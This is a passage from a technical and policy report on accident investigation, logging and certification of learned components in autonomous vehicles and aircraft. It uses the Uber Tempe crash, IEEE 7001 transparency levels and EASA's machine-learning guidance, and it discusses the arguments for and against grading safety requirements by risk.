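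These links are coarser than links to code, which is a problem when the maker retrains the network. Sahar Kokaly, also writing in Antoniol and colleagues' collection, describes software that uses trace links to find the parts of a safety case affected by a change and to ignore harmless changes, such as a new name. Retraining can alter every weight, and nobody can tell from the new weights whether the change was harmless. The maker therefore has to treat the new file as a new component and repeat every test linked to it.

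The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN aimed to make such links run from end to end. Its partners include RISE, the Swedish institute where Borg and his co-authors worked. According to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the project planned deep-learning software that could explain why it meets its safety requirements, with case studies on cars, trains and spacecraft. It also planned a graded approach, with increasingly complex safety designs for uses with different levels of criticality. Certification experts from inside and outside the project were to review the results. These are objectives rather than results, so they show only what engineers thought certification would need.

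### What investigators found after the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used Uber's records to reconstruct what the software had done.

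| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
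| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software kept predicting the wrong path. The software normally used an object's past positions to predict its path, but it stopped using them whenever the object's class changed. Suppose a person is 8 metres to the left of the car's lane and, one second later, 6.6 metres. Software needs both positions to calculate that the person is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in about five seconds. After a class change, Uber's software assumed that the object was standing still or, if the new class was "vehicle" or "bicycle",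 that it might travel along its lane like other traffic. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither assumption placed the woman in the car's path.

The software then delayed braking. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber said it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. After that second, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

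The records are detailed enough to estimate how much the delay mattered. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking at once within its own limits, the braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. The 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency mattered much more.

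Investigators could locate these faults because the software was modular and Uber had logged the results passed between its stages. The log showed that the radar had detected the woman 3.6 seconds before she became visible in the camera recordings. She became visible there only about two seconds before impact, so the video alone might have led investigators to think that the sensors had missed someone in dark clothing at night.

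The investigators depended heavily on Uber. The Volvo's control modules had also recorded the car's movements, so the NTSB could compare those records with Uber's data. It had no second source for the object classes and predicted paths. Uber supplied the playback of the sensor data, and the chief of staff of its self-driving division was a member of the investigation's vehicle automation group.

The sequence of classes in these records is more certain than the reason for it. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. But it also reports that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for somebody it had continually classified as a pedestrian, so the design apparently allowed for pedestrians there. The driving software's log also did not show why the operator did not brake. Investigators learned from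 a cabin camera and phone records that she had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show, and they concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### What an end-to-end network would have left behind

Suppose Uber's car had used an end-to-end network with the same sensors. A log of its inputs and outputs would have contained the radar signal from the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and shown that the car did not brake for her. Investigators could have concluded that the sensors had worked and the network had not responded properly. They could not have learned from the log that the car took her for a vehicle, since the network might never have classified her, or found the rule that discarded her past positions, since an end-to-end network would not have had one.

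To repair the fault, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changed. The developers of an end-to-end network would instead have had to collect or simulate similar scenes, retrain the network and test whether it still made the mistake.

Storing every number that the network computed would not have closed the gap, because the numbers have no labels such as "bicycle" or "stationary". If the network always gives the same output for the same input, engineers can also recompute those numbers later from the sensor data and the weights. Developers can train the network to output a readable list of objects too, but as with UniAD, the list explains the driving only if the planner uses it.

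What investigators can establish therefore depends on what they have to work with.

| What investigators have | What they could establish about Tempe |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The sensors detected the woman, and the car did not brake for her |
| Intermediate states | Her class kept changing, and the predicted paths were wrong |
| An exact replay | The same software makes the same decisions from the same data |
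| Replays with one factor changed | Whether keeping her past positions would have made the car brake |

Only the last of these identifies a cause by experiment, although a readable rule in the code can make the cause fairly clear without an experiment.

### Why a replay can fail, and what it leaves unexplained

To replay a decision, engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the software. Some planners use random numbers, so a second run can produce a different decision. Suppose the tractor's planner draws 100 possible paths at random, and 3% of the paths it could draw would avoid a worker. The chance that it finds none of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If that happened in the accident, about 19 out of 20 replays would show the tractor avoiding the worker. The maker can prevent this mismatch by logging the seed, the number that started the random sequence.

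Timing can also change the result of a replay. The planner uses the latest message from the detector, which may arrive just too late for one planning cycle if the computer is busy. If the replay runs on a faster computer, the message arrives in time and the tractor brakes one cycle earlier. In the invented accident, braking a fifth of a second earlier would have prevented the injury to the worker's ankle.

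The order in which a processor adds numbers can change the total, because computers round their results. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Processors that do many additions at once may not always do them in the same order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision when a probability is very close to a threshold.

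A replay will also fail if the maker has updated the network and kept no copy of the old one. An exact replay needs the original weights, software, map and sensor calibration as well as the sensor data. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly classified the woman about 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is useful evidence, though from Uber itself, that the new software would have handled the scene better. But the new version kept past positions, handled emergencies differently and included other changes, so the test could not show which change was responsible for the improvement.

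An exact replay doesn't explain the detector's behaviour either. However many times engineers replayed the tractor's accident, they would see the detector lower its probability from 0.65 to 0.2 without learning why. The replay does give them a fixed starting point for experiments, such as painting out the floodlight's reflection. Without an exact replay, they could not tell whether a different result came from the missing reflection or from chance.

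### Recorder rules for automated vehicles

An ordinary car's event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar measurements around the time of a crash. It would have shown how fast Uber's car was going, but not how the car's software had classified the woman. Regulators have therefore developed rules for a separate recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global regulations for fully automated driving, approved by a United Nations forum in June 2026, require such a recorder. They were not yet in force in early December. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object to the draft, numbered Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. It covers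 passenger cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, so a tractor that never leaves a fenced yard would probably fall outside it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the rules as relying more on safety cases and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Vehicle approval will therefore depend partly on how well makers can link their safety claims to evidence.

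According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of UN recommendations, the recorder logs the times of events, such as when the automated system was switched on or left its operational design domain. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also stores continuous data on the vehicle's movements and sensors. A proposed correction to the draft regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. That would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact.

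Images would show the woman but not how the system's classification of her changed. The UN working group on recorders has also agreed on a definition of detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The agreement suggests that recorders will store some intermediate results, which suits modular vehicles better than end-to-end ones. In February 2026 the group had still not decided whether the storage must resist fire, or what ordinary crash recorders must store in automated vehicles.

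TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* adds that the recorder must keep data for a set period, protect it from tampering and let authorised people retrieve it in a standard format. These conditions would make investigators less dependent on a maker's cooperation than they were in Tempe. An exact replay would still require the maker to keep the weights, the software and any random seeds. A recorder that stores detailed data only around collisions cannot show how often the same fault occurred without hurting anyone.

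### Scoring how well a robot can be audited

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, software that records each decision a robot makes. It links each detected object to the sensor readings behind it, and each inference, such as "aisle blocked", to the objects it was based on. It also records the chosen action, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and what would have changed it, and checks whether the robot moved as intended. In one example, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the record showed that it would have slowed instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

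TRACE scores these records in three ways:

- Evidence traceability is the share of the factors in a decision that the log links to a sensor reading. If the tractor's decision depended on four factors and the log linked three of them, the score would be 75%.
- Temporal continuity is the share of the time that the records cover.
- Decision reconstructability is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason.

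In a simulated warehouse, TRACE scored 98.6%, 99.0% and 98.1% on these measures over 500 decisions. It added about 0.12 milliseconds to each decision. Temel compared it with LIME and two other explanation methods, but estimated their scores from their designs instead of running them.

The paper's figure of 98.1% for reconstructability is doubtful, because it also reports that 23 of the 500 decisions could not be fully reconstructed, which gives 95.4%. The simulation's settings imply a similar figure. Temel set the software to cut off the written reason in 2% of cases and to leave the "what would have changed it" analysis unfinished in 2.5%. If these failures are independent, 0.98 × 0.975, or 95.6%, of decisions should have neither. The score therefore mostly reflects failure rates that Temel chose, and a real robot's rates could be very different.

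The scores also measure whether the log contains a reason, not whether the reason is faithful. TRACE can use neural networks for perception, but it needs each module to pass on its intermediate results, so an end-to-end network would first need extra outputs. Temel acknowledges that the test did not examine whether investigators would find the records useful.

Storage is another limit. At ten decisions a second, TRACE would produce 70 to 175 megabytes an hour, or 70 to 175 terabytes a year for the 200 tractors. These records are far too small to include the raw sensor data needed for a replay. To save space, Temel proposes keeping full records of every decision for 24 hours, then keeping them only for decisions the software has flagged and summarizing the rest. This would work well for an emergency stop, which the software would flag as unusual. But when the tractor's detector lowered its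 probability to 0.2, the planner received nothing that would trigger a flag. If nobody reported a near miss until two days later, the full record would already have been deleted.

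## How IEEE 7001 and European aviation guidance grade the requirements

TRACE scores a robot's records as a percentage. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 instead sets levels, and an assessor only has to decide whether a robot has reached each one. Europe's aviation regulator also uses levels, but to decide how much evidence a maker must produce and which systems it will not yet accept.

### The ladders of IEEE 7001

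*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. The draft has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable), for each of five groups of recipients: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each level specifies a property, and the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has it, with no partial credit.

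The table gives shortened versions of the definitions for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | Level 2 in a standard format, plus high-level decisions |
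| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | Level 3, plus the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Level 4, plus tools for displaying the log |

The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, keeps the five groups and has five levels for each, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The final definitions may differ from the draft's, especially at level 5 for users, which was blank in the draft.

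Unlike the levels for investigators, the levels for users do not build on each other, so a robot could reach level 3 for users by answering "why" questions even if it came without a manual.

The invented yard accident shows what each level adds for investigators. At level 1, they could watch the worker step out in front of a tractor that had not slowed down. The level 2 log would show that the lidar had picked up the shape at 20 metres and that the emergency brake had reacted at 7 metres. Level 3 would add the planner's decision to maintain the tractor's speed. Level 4 would add the reason for that decision, that the detector put the probability of a person at only 0.2. No level requires the maker to explain why the probability had fallen.

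The draft's working group wrote level 1 to match what well-designed robots already had or could easily add. It deliberately set some higher levels, including the "why" and "what if" functions, beyond what engineers could do at the time. Language models have since made it much easier to build a function that answers "why" fluently, but the tests on Alpamayo and AutoVLA showed that such answers may have little to do with how a vehicle steers. An assessor who checked only that the function was present would pass such a system. Because the draft's definition of transparency rules out false information, a careful assessor should also test whether the answers are faithful, but the levels do not specify how.

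Winfield and colleagues acknowledge related problems. The drafters disagreed about whether investigators should get a plain log or an explanation, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation and could introduce errors. They also struggled to decide whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part without understanding what the parts do together. Explanations can also make people too confident in a system, so a higher level for users is not always safer.

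### Why a hospital robot can stop at level 3

A maker can use the standard to assess a finished system or to specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the second use with an invented company, nextVac, which makes vacuum-cleaning robots for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes.

| Group | Levels required | What the company would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A full manual and an interactive online guide |
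| General public | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds, and information about its sensors and stored data |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of how the company validated the robot, and a simulation |
| Investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers | 4 | Quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

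The specification also gives reasons for the levels it omits. The robot needs no "why" or "what if" function because it has few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. Investigators don't need the reasons for its actions either, partly because of this and partly because it will not learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in making a company justify the levels it leaves out, and this may be the most useful practice for a regulator to copy. If a maker has to write "the robot will not learn", the regulator can check that claim and reopen the question if a later model does learn.

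The investigators' row of the example has a flaw. Level 3 requires a log in an existing open or industry format, but according to the paper, no such format yet existed for robots in general. The nextVac specification mentions only that decisions are recorded. Under a strict yes-or-no test, the robot would get level 2.

An invented robot teddy bear is given lower levels: 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the public, and 2 for each of the other groups. It has a camera, an internet connection and a chatbot, and one of its hazards is that a child could become addicted to it. The bear is arguably harder to understand than the vacuum cleaner, yet its maker records less about its decisions. The standard allows this because the maker chooses the levels.

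### Level 1 for one group counts as compliance

The draft gives a system one of six possible scores, starting at zero, for each of five groups, and the system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. The tractor's maker could therefore write a manual, fit no recorder, show the certifier nothing and still describe the tractor as compliant.

Winfield and colleagues reply that it would be misleading to say only that a system complies, and that the correct description is its full profile of levels with the evidence for each. They accept that level 1 for one group might be enough for a harmless machine in a restricted setting. For anything else, they want an ethical risk assessment to determine the levels, and they expect safety-critical systems to need higher ones.

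This reply works if buyers and regulators ask for the profile. A salesperson can still advertise that a system "complies with IEEE 7001", because the standard supplies a scale but doesn't set how high a system must be on it. In the notation used for the two planners, it provides a way to measure e but doesn't specify f(s), the level required at each degree of severity. A regulator could specify f(s) by setting a minimum profile for each kind of machine, such as level 4 for investigators wherever a failure could kill. Winfield and colleagues hoped that separate standards for fields such as vehicles and healthcare would make the general definitions more precise.

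### The two scales in European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) links its demands to severity. In March 2024 it published Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning in aviation. The paper isn't binding, but makers can use it to anticipate what the agency is likely to ask for, and the agency can apply the paper's objectives to individual projects.

EASA grades its objectives by assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure would be, and by AI level, which depends on what is left for people to do. For aircraft, its table of objectives covers assurance levels A to D but not E, the fifth level in the software standard DO-178C, at which a failure has no effect on safety. Air traffic systems have an equivalent scale of assurance levels.

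| AI level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1A | The system improves what a person perceives; the person decides and acts |
| 1B | The system also helps the person choose; the person still decides and acts |
| 2A | The system can act by itself in support of the user's goal; the user oversees it and can override it |
| 2B | The system and the user work towards a shared goal; the user can still override it |
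| 3A | The system decides and acts; a person safeguards it |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision |

The two scales are largely independent. A display that outlines the runway for a pilot would have a low AI level (level 1), because the pilot does all the flying, but a high assurance level, because a wrong outline in low cloud could contribute to a crash. A system that reorders a cabin's coffee supplies without human approval would have a high AI level and a low assurance level.

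Each objective is marked for both assurance level and the machine's level of authority. At a given assurance level, the maker must meet the objective and have someone independent confirm it, must meet it without that confirmation, or may decide whether to meet it. On the authority scale, an objective applies either to all the levels that Issue 2 covers or only from 1B, 2A or 2B upwards, so giving the machine more authority can add objectives but never remove them.

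Every maker must carry out the whole "trustworthiness analysis", which describes the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. This sets a minimum for analysis but not for explanation, because the explanation objectives are in the guidance on assurance and human factors, whose depth can vary with both scales.

### Explanation, generalisation and recording

EASA divides explanation by recipient, though less finely than IEEE 7001. Developers, certifiers and investigators need detail about how the model works. The maker has to identify which of them need an explanation and find a method that provides it. The objectives for these recipients also cover the system's ability to report its confidence in an output and to check that its inputs are within the range for which its performance holds.

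Pilots and controllers need explanations they can use while working. The objectives for them cover an explanation's clarity, timing and level of detail, and whether the user can ask for more. Under one objective, the user should be able to judge from the explanation whether the system's decision is appropriate. Another requires the maker to ensure that the explanation is valid, which is closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the IEEE levels for users.

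Users need explanations for different purposes at different AI levels. At level 1, a pilot uses an explanation to decide whether to follow the system's advice, and at level 2 to decide whether to override an action the system may already have started. Level 3B has no user to receive an explanation, so explanations for investigators matter more, and these depend on records. Issue 2 includes an objective to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, both for accident investigations and for continuous in-service safety monitoring.

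The objectives on generalisation concern verification. A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the inputs used to measure it. EASA wants makers to state this bound as a number and then check it on test data they kept out of training.

The bound is easy to calculate if engineers finish the network first and then test it on n independent images. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the standard inequality gives the 15,000 images mentioned earlier. It is much harder to calculate from the training images, because the training algorithm chose the network to suit them. The bound must then hold for every one of the M networks that training could have produced:

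n = ln(M/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the engineers choose among 1,000 networks, they need about 50,000 images. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the formula asks for about 110 billion images. Researchers have sharper methods, but the example shows why a useful bound for a large network is hard to get before testing.

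EASA admits that methods for meeting some of its objectives are not ready, such as generalisation bounds for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. Like the upper levels of IEEE 7001, parts of the guidance describe what EASA would like engineers to be able to do. IEEE deals with this by letting makers choose a lower level, while EASA keeps machine learning out of the functions where the missing methods matter most.

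### The excluded levels and the "black box"

Issue 2 states that EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at assurance levels C and D. Unsupervised learning may be used only at level D. The agency cites little experience with the guidance in operation and a lack of accepted methods for some objectives at the highest levels. It promises to revisit these limits as experience grows.

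The scheme is therefore graded up to level C and absolute above it. For now, EASA would not accept a learned component at level A or B, regardless of the amount of test data, explanation or good performance. This differs from an absolute requirement for explanation, which a maker might one day meet by supplying a perfect explanation.

Aircraft engineers can often assign a component a lower assurance level if an independent component would contain its failure. EASA doesn't allow this reduction for parts within an AI/ML constituent, its term for the bounded unit that contains a learned model, so makers also can't avoid the limit by adding a backup within the constituent.

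*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies EASA's objectives to simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The developers trained small networks to reproduce the system's tables, ran them on every entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the combined system checks these stored answers first, so it gives the correct advisory for all of the roughly 38.6 million table entries.

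A generalisation bound is unnecessary here because there are no unseen entries. The developers used the same data for training and testing, which would be a serious mistake with a pedestrian detector. The guarantee covers only the entries. It does not extend to states between them or show that the original table was right. Even so, this is far stronger evidence than anyone has for a camera-based network. In the United States, ACAS Xa software must meet level B. If EASA assigned the same level, Issue 2 would exclude the network, along with every other learned component at that level, however the developers had verified it.

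Below the excluded levels, the guidance is less strict. EASA writes that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" and that makers may therefore be unable to meet every objective on assurance and human factors. The maker then has to consider whether its work on explanation and learning is enough, or whether the system needs a further layer of protection to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

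For a learned component at level C, the maker could therefore make up for a gap in explanation by adding a safeguard. A compensating rule would let the maker do so with a good performance score. A safeguard still works if the maker has overestimated the network, but a good score may be part of that overestimate. However, the prose of Issue 2 does not specify how much explanation can be missing before no safeguard is enough, so two assessors could judge the same system differently.

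In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, the pilots' federation, describes "black box" systems, whose inputs and decisions nobody can understand or track, as unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. This position is close to an absolute requirement, and it would apply at level C as well as at level A.

### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 draft

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with proposal NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, and a second proposal is planned for 2026 to fit the general framework to each branch of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by 10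 September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal involves "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and does not allow a system to keep learning in service. Makers may update a model only through a controlled, documented change, and they must keep traceable records for oversight and investigations.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also adds AI level 3, which extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

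*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a human.

The post also introduces the idea of "net safety benefit". If a maker can demonstrate that its system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board may lower the required assurance level by one step. The board may not lower it for the most catastrophic failures or below a fixed minimum. Aviation's assurance levels have traditionally depended on what happens when something fails, with no credit for accidents that a system prevents. The change would bring the scheme closer to grading by risk.

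It is less clear whether the draft still excludes machine learning from levels A and B. The post mentions strict limits on criticality for off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, and the restrictions on lowering assurance levels, but neither establishes whether a purpose-built network could be used at levels A and B. The draft may also change after the consultation.

One reason for the original exclusion, the lack of accepted methods, remains. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a joint European and American industry standard for machine learning in aviation was still a draft in October, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Experience will take longer to gain. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at AI level 2 or 3A before 2035.

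### The yard tractor under both schemes

IEEE 7001 covers all autonomous systems, so it applies directly to yard tractors, although it was not written specifically for them. The aviation guidance can serve only as an analogy.

Under IEEE 7001, the maker would start with a profile. The remote operator needs a manual and a reason for each stop, which means levels 1 and 3 for users. An operator with four seconds to act has no time for a "what if" function, though it could help with training. Investigators should get level 4 because the tractor chooses among many possible paths and its detector's behaviour comes from training, so neither of the reasons for stopping at level 3 with the hospital robot applies. Certifiers should get enough material to repeat the maker's tests, including details of where the training images came from.

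The two planners' profiles would then differ only in the level for investigators. The readable planner can log a true reason for every decision, so it reaches level 4. The opaque planner could also log a reason for every decision, but only 60% of the reasons would be faithful, so it would stay at level 3 if the assessor applied the draft's honesty requirement. The maker could publish either profile and deploy either planner, and neither profile would show that one planner has four times as many collisions as the other.

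The aviation scheme would be much harsher. The tractor decides and acts by itself while one operator watches three vehicles, so it would be AI level 3A, for which Issue 2 has no objectives. Giving each tractor its own operator, with full oversight and the power to override, might bring it down to level 2. But a person the detector missed could still die, which in aviation would normally mean assurance level A or B. Both planners depend on the learned detector, so EASA would accept neither tractor. The emergency brake would not help, because a backup cannot lower the detector's assurance level.

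The maker could instead take the detector out of the safety argument. If a hand-written rule kept the tractor to 2 metres per second near every parked trailer and the lidar brake could always stop it in time, a mistake by the detector would only delay the tractor by a few seconds. The maker could then argue that the detector belongs at level D. An assessor would have to decide whether this changes the consequences of a failure or amounts to the forbidden reduction. That should depend on whether the slow tractor would still be safe with the detector switched off, which the maker can test.

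The June draft would at least cover a tractor at level 3A. The opaque planner's collision record might also count as a net safety benefit and lower the planner's assurance level from B to C, if the fleet had run long enough to prove the difference. According to the same blog post, EASA would let makers gather data in "shadow operations". On the tractor, this could mean running the network alongside a human driver without connecting it to the brakes. Engineers could then count the workers the network failed to detect without endangering them. They would learn less about the planner, because the driver, not the network, would determine what happened next.

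Delegated oversight looks less promising for the yard. A watchful human would notice the worker at the corner of the trailer before they stepped out. The emergency brake cannot do this, and a technical overseer would need its own learned detector to recognise people in the rain. The maker would then have to verify a second opaque component and show that the two detectors do not miss the same workers.

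A regulator could use the two schemes together. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks only that explanations fit "the safety and operational context", and an IEEE 7001 profile would make that phrase testable. The regulator might require level 4 for investigators and level 3 for operators on any driverless vehicle that works among people, and use the assurance level to decide how thoroughly the maker must test the detector.

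## The case against grading and the duties the law fixes

A regulator who set minimum IEEE 7001 profiles and borrowed aviation's assurance levels would still have to answer critics who think grading is wrong in principle. Most published criticism concerns a particular scheme, so the four general objections discussed here are reconstructions, except for points attributed to a named author.

### Grading by a risk nobody can measure

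A regulator who grades requirements by risk has to know a system's risk before choosing what level of testing and records to require. For an opaque system, knowledge of the risk comes from those same tests and records.

Suppose a regulator offers lighter requirements to any tractor that kills at most one person per 100 million hours. To prove that rate, the fleet of 200 tractors would have to run for 300 years without a death. The maker will offer an estimate instead, and if the estimate is too low, the lighter requirements will apply to a tractor that needed the strict ones. Butler and Finelli's calculations support the premise that operating a system can't practically prove such a low failure rate, although they were criticising claims of very high reliability, not grading.

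The best reply to this objection is to grade by severity alone. A regulator needs to know only a tractor's weight, its speed and that people walk in the yard to see that it could kill a worker. The objection does not apply to DO-178C, which sets its levels by severity, but it does apply to the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of grading, which includes likelihood, and to the "net safety benefit" in the June draft of the European aviation guidance.

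However, severity is a coarse measure. Almost any vehicle that moves among people can kill someone, so a yard tractor at 18 km/h would be in the same class as an equally heavy lorry at 90 km/h, which has 25 times the kinetic energy. A regulator could divide the class by energy or by the number of people exposed, since both can be estimated without testing the software.

The objection also applies when a maker wants credit for a safeguard. The emergency brake can lower the detector's class only if the two rarely fail together, and the maker may be unable to prove that claim about probability. A regulator could avoid the problem by giving credit only for safeguards that physically limit the harm, such as a fence or a speed limiter.

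### Makers who argue for a lower class

A lower class saves a maker money. Under DO-178C, moving from level C to level D removes 36 of 62 objectives. The maker also knows more about its system than the regulator does, so it can describe the system in whatever way leads to the cheaper class.

Future Farming's *The autonomous tractor is a reality but what about legal liability* makes a related complaint about the CE mark, which a maker uses to declare that its machine complies with European law. It compares this to a butcher inspecting his own meat. A maker may have to justify the mark after an accident, but by then somebody may be hurt.

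The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show the danger of putting a hazard in the wrong class. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of the aircraft's stability software as "major" in normal flight, two classes below "catastrophic". In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests for this assessment had not reproduced the sensor fault involved in the accidents or the many alerts it could set off. This could have happened without dishonesty, because an honest mistake about the class has the same effect as a self-serving one.

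The obvious remedy is to have an independent body assign the classes, but that body needs its own information. In Boeing's case, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. Regulators can also base the classes on facts that are hard to dispute, such as a vehicle's weight and top speed.

An absolute requirement has the same weakness, because makers can dispute whether it applies to them. A maker who persuades the regulator that its product is not "safety-critical" escapes the whole requirement, while a maker who wins a dispute over its product's level in a five-level scheme escapes only part of it.

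European legislators faced this problem in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, treats some AI systems as high-risk because they are safety components of products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component partly by its intended purpose, and its preamble leaves the provider to determine that purpose. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or automation do not qualify as safety components. The tractor's maker could therefore say that its detector is intended to avoid needless stops.

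The amendment closes most of this gap. It treats an AI system as a safety component, whatever the system's purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Because the test depends on the consequences of failure, relabelling the detector does not help. But somebody still has to judge those consequences, and the maker will probably argue that the emergency brake would stop the tractor if the detector failed.

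### Reasons owed to an injured person

Suppose a small robot that plugs in the tractors' charging cables crushes a technician's hand. The regulator had put the robot in a low class, so it keeps few records and explains nothing. The objection to grading is that people are owed reasons because of what happened to them, whatever class the machine was assigned beforehand, so a lower class should not weaken the demand for explanations. The House of Lords committee held a similar view.

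The premise about what people are owed is persuasive, but the maker, rather than the robot, can give the reasons, as the tractor's maker could.

European law increasingly puts this burden on the organisation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A court may also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. A maker that cannot explain its product therefore runs a greater risk of being held liable.

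But an organisation cannot disclose what it never recorded. If the charging robot kept no log, its maker could describe the design but could not say whether the robot had sensed the hand. The objection therefore supports a minimum requirement for decision traceability in every class, even where the regulator demands no explanation of individual decisions. For a simple robot, logging sensor readings, commands and the software version would cost little.

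### Good averages and rare catastrophes

An average death rate counts one accident that kills 20 people the same as 20 accidents that kill one person each. The large accident may be harder to prevent or to recover from, and it is much less likely to appear in a short record. A low average death rate is therefore a poor reason to relax a requirement.

Suppose a faulty software update could make all 200 tractors ignore people in waterproof clothing, and would kill 20 workers before anyone stopped the fleet. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 a year, but the fleet has a 90% chance of going ten years without the accident (0.99¹⁰). A readable planner that killed one worker every two years would average 0.5 deaths a year and, in most decades, have a much worse record.

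This objection is strongest against rules that let a good record make up for missing evidence. It has less force against grading by severity, which is already based on the worst failure. The usual reply is to add a limit that applies however good the average is. Under a policy that Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2001, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is more than one in 5,000 a year. At exactly that limit, an accident with 50 deaths would add only one death per century to the average.

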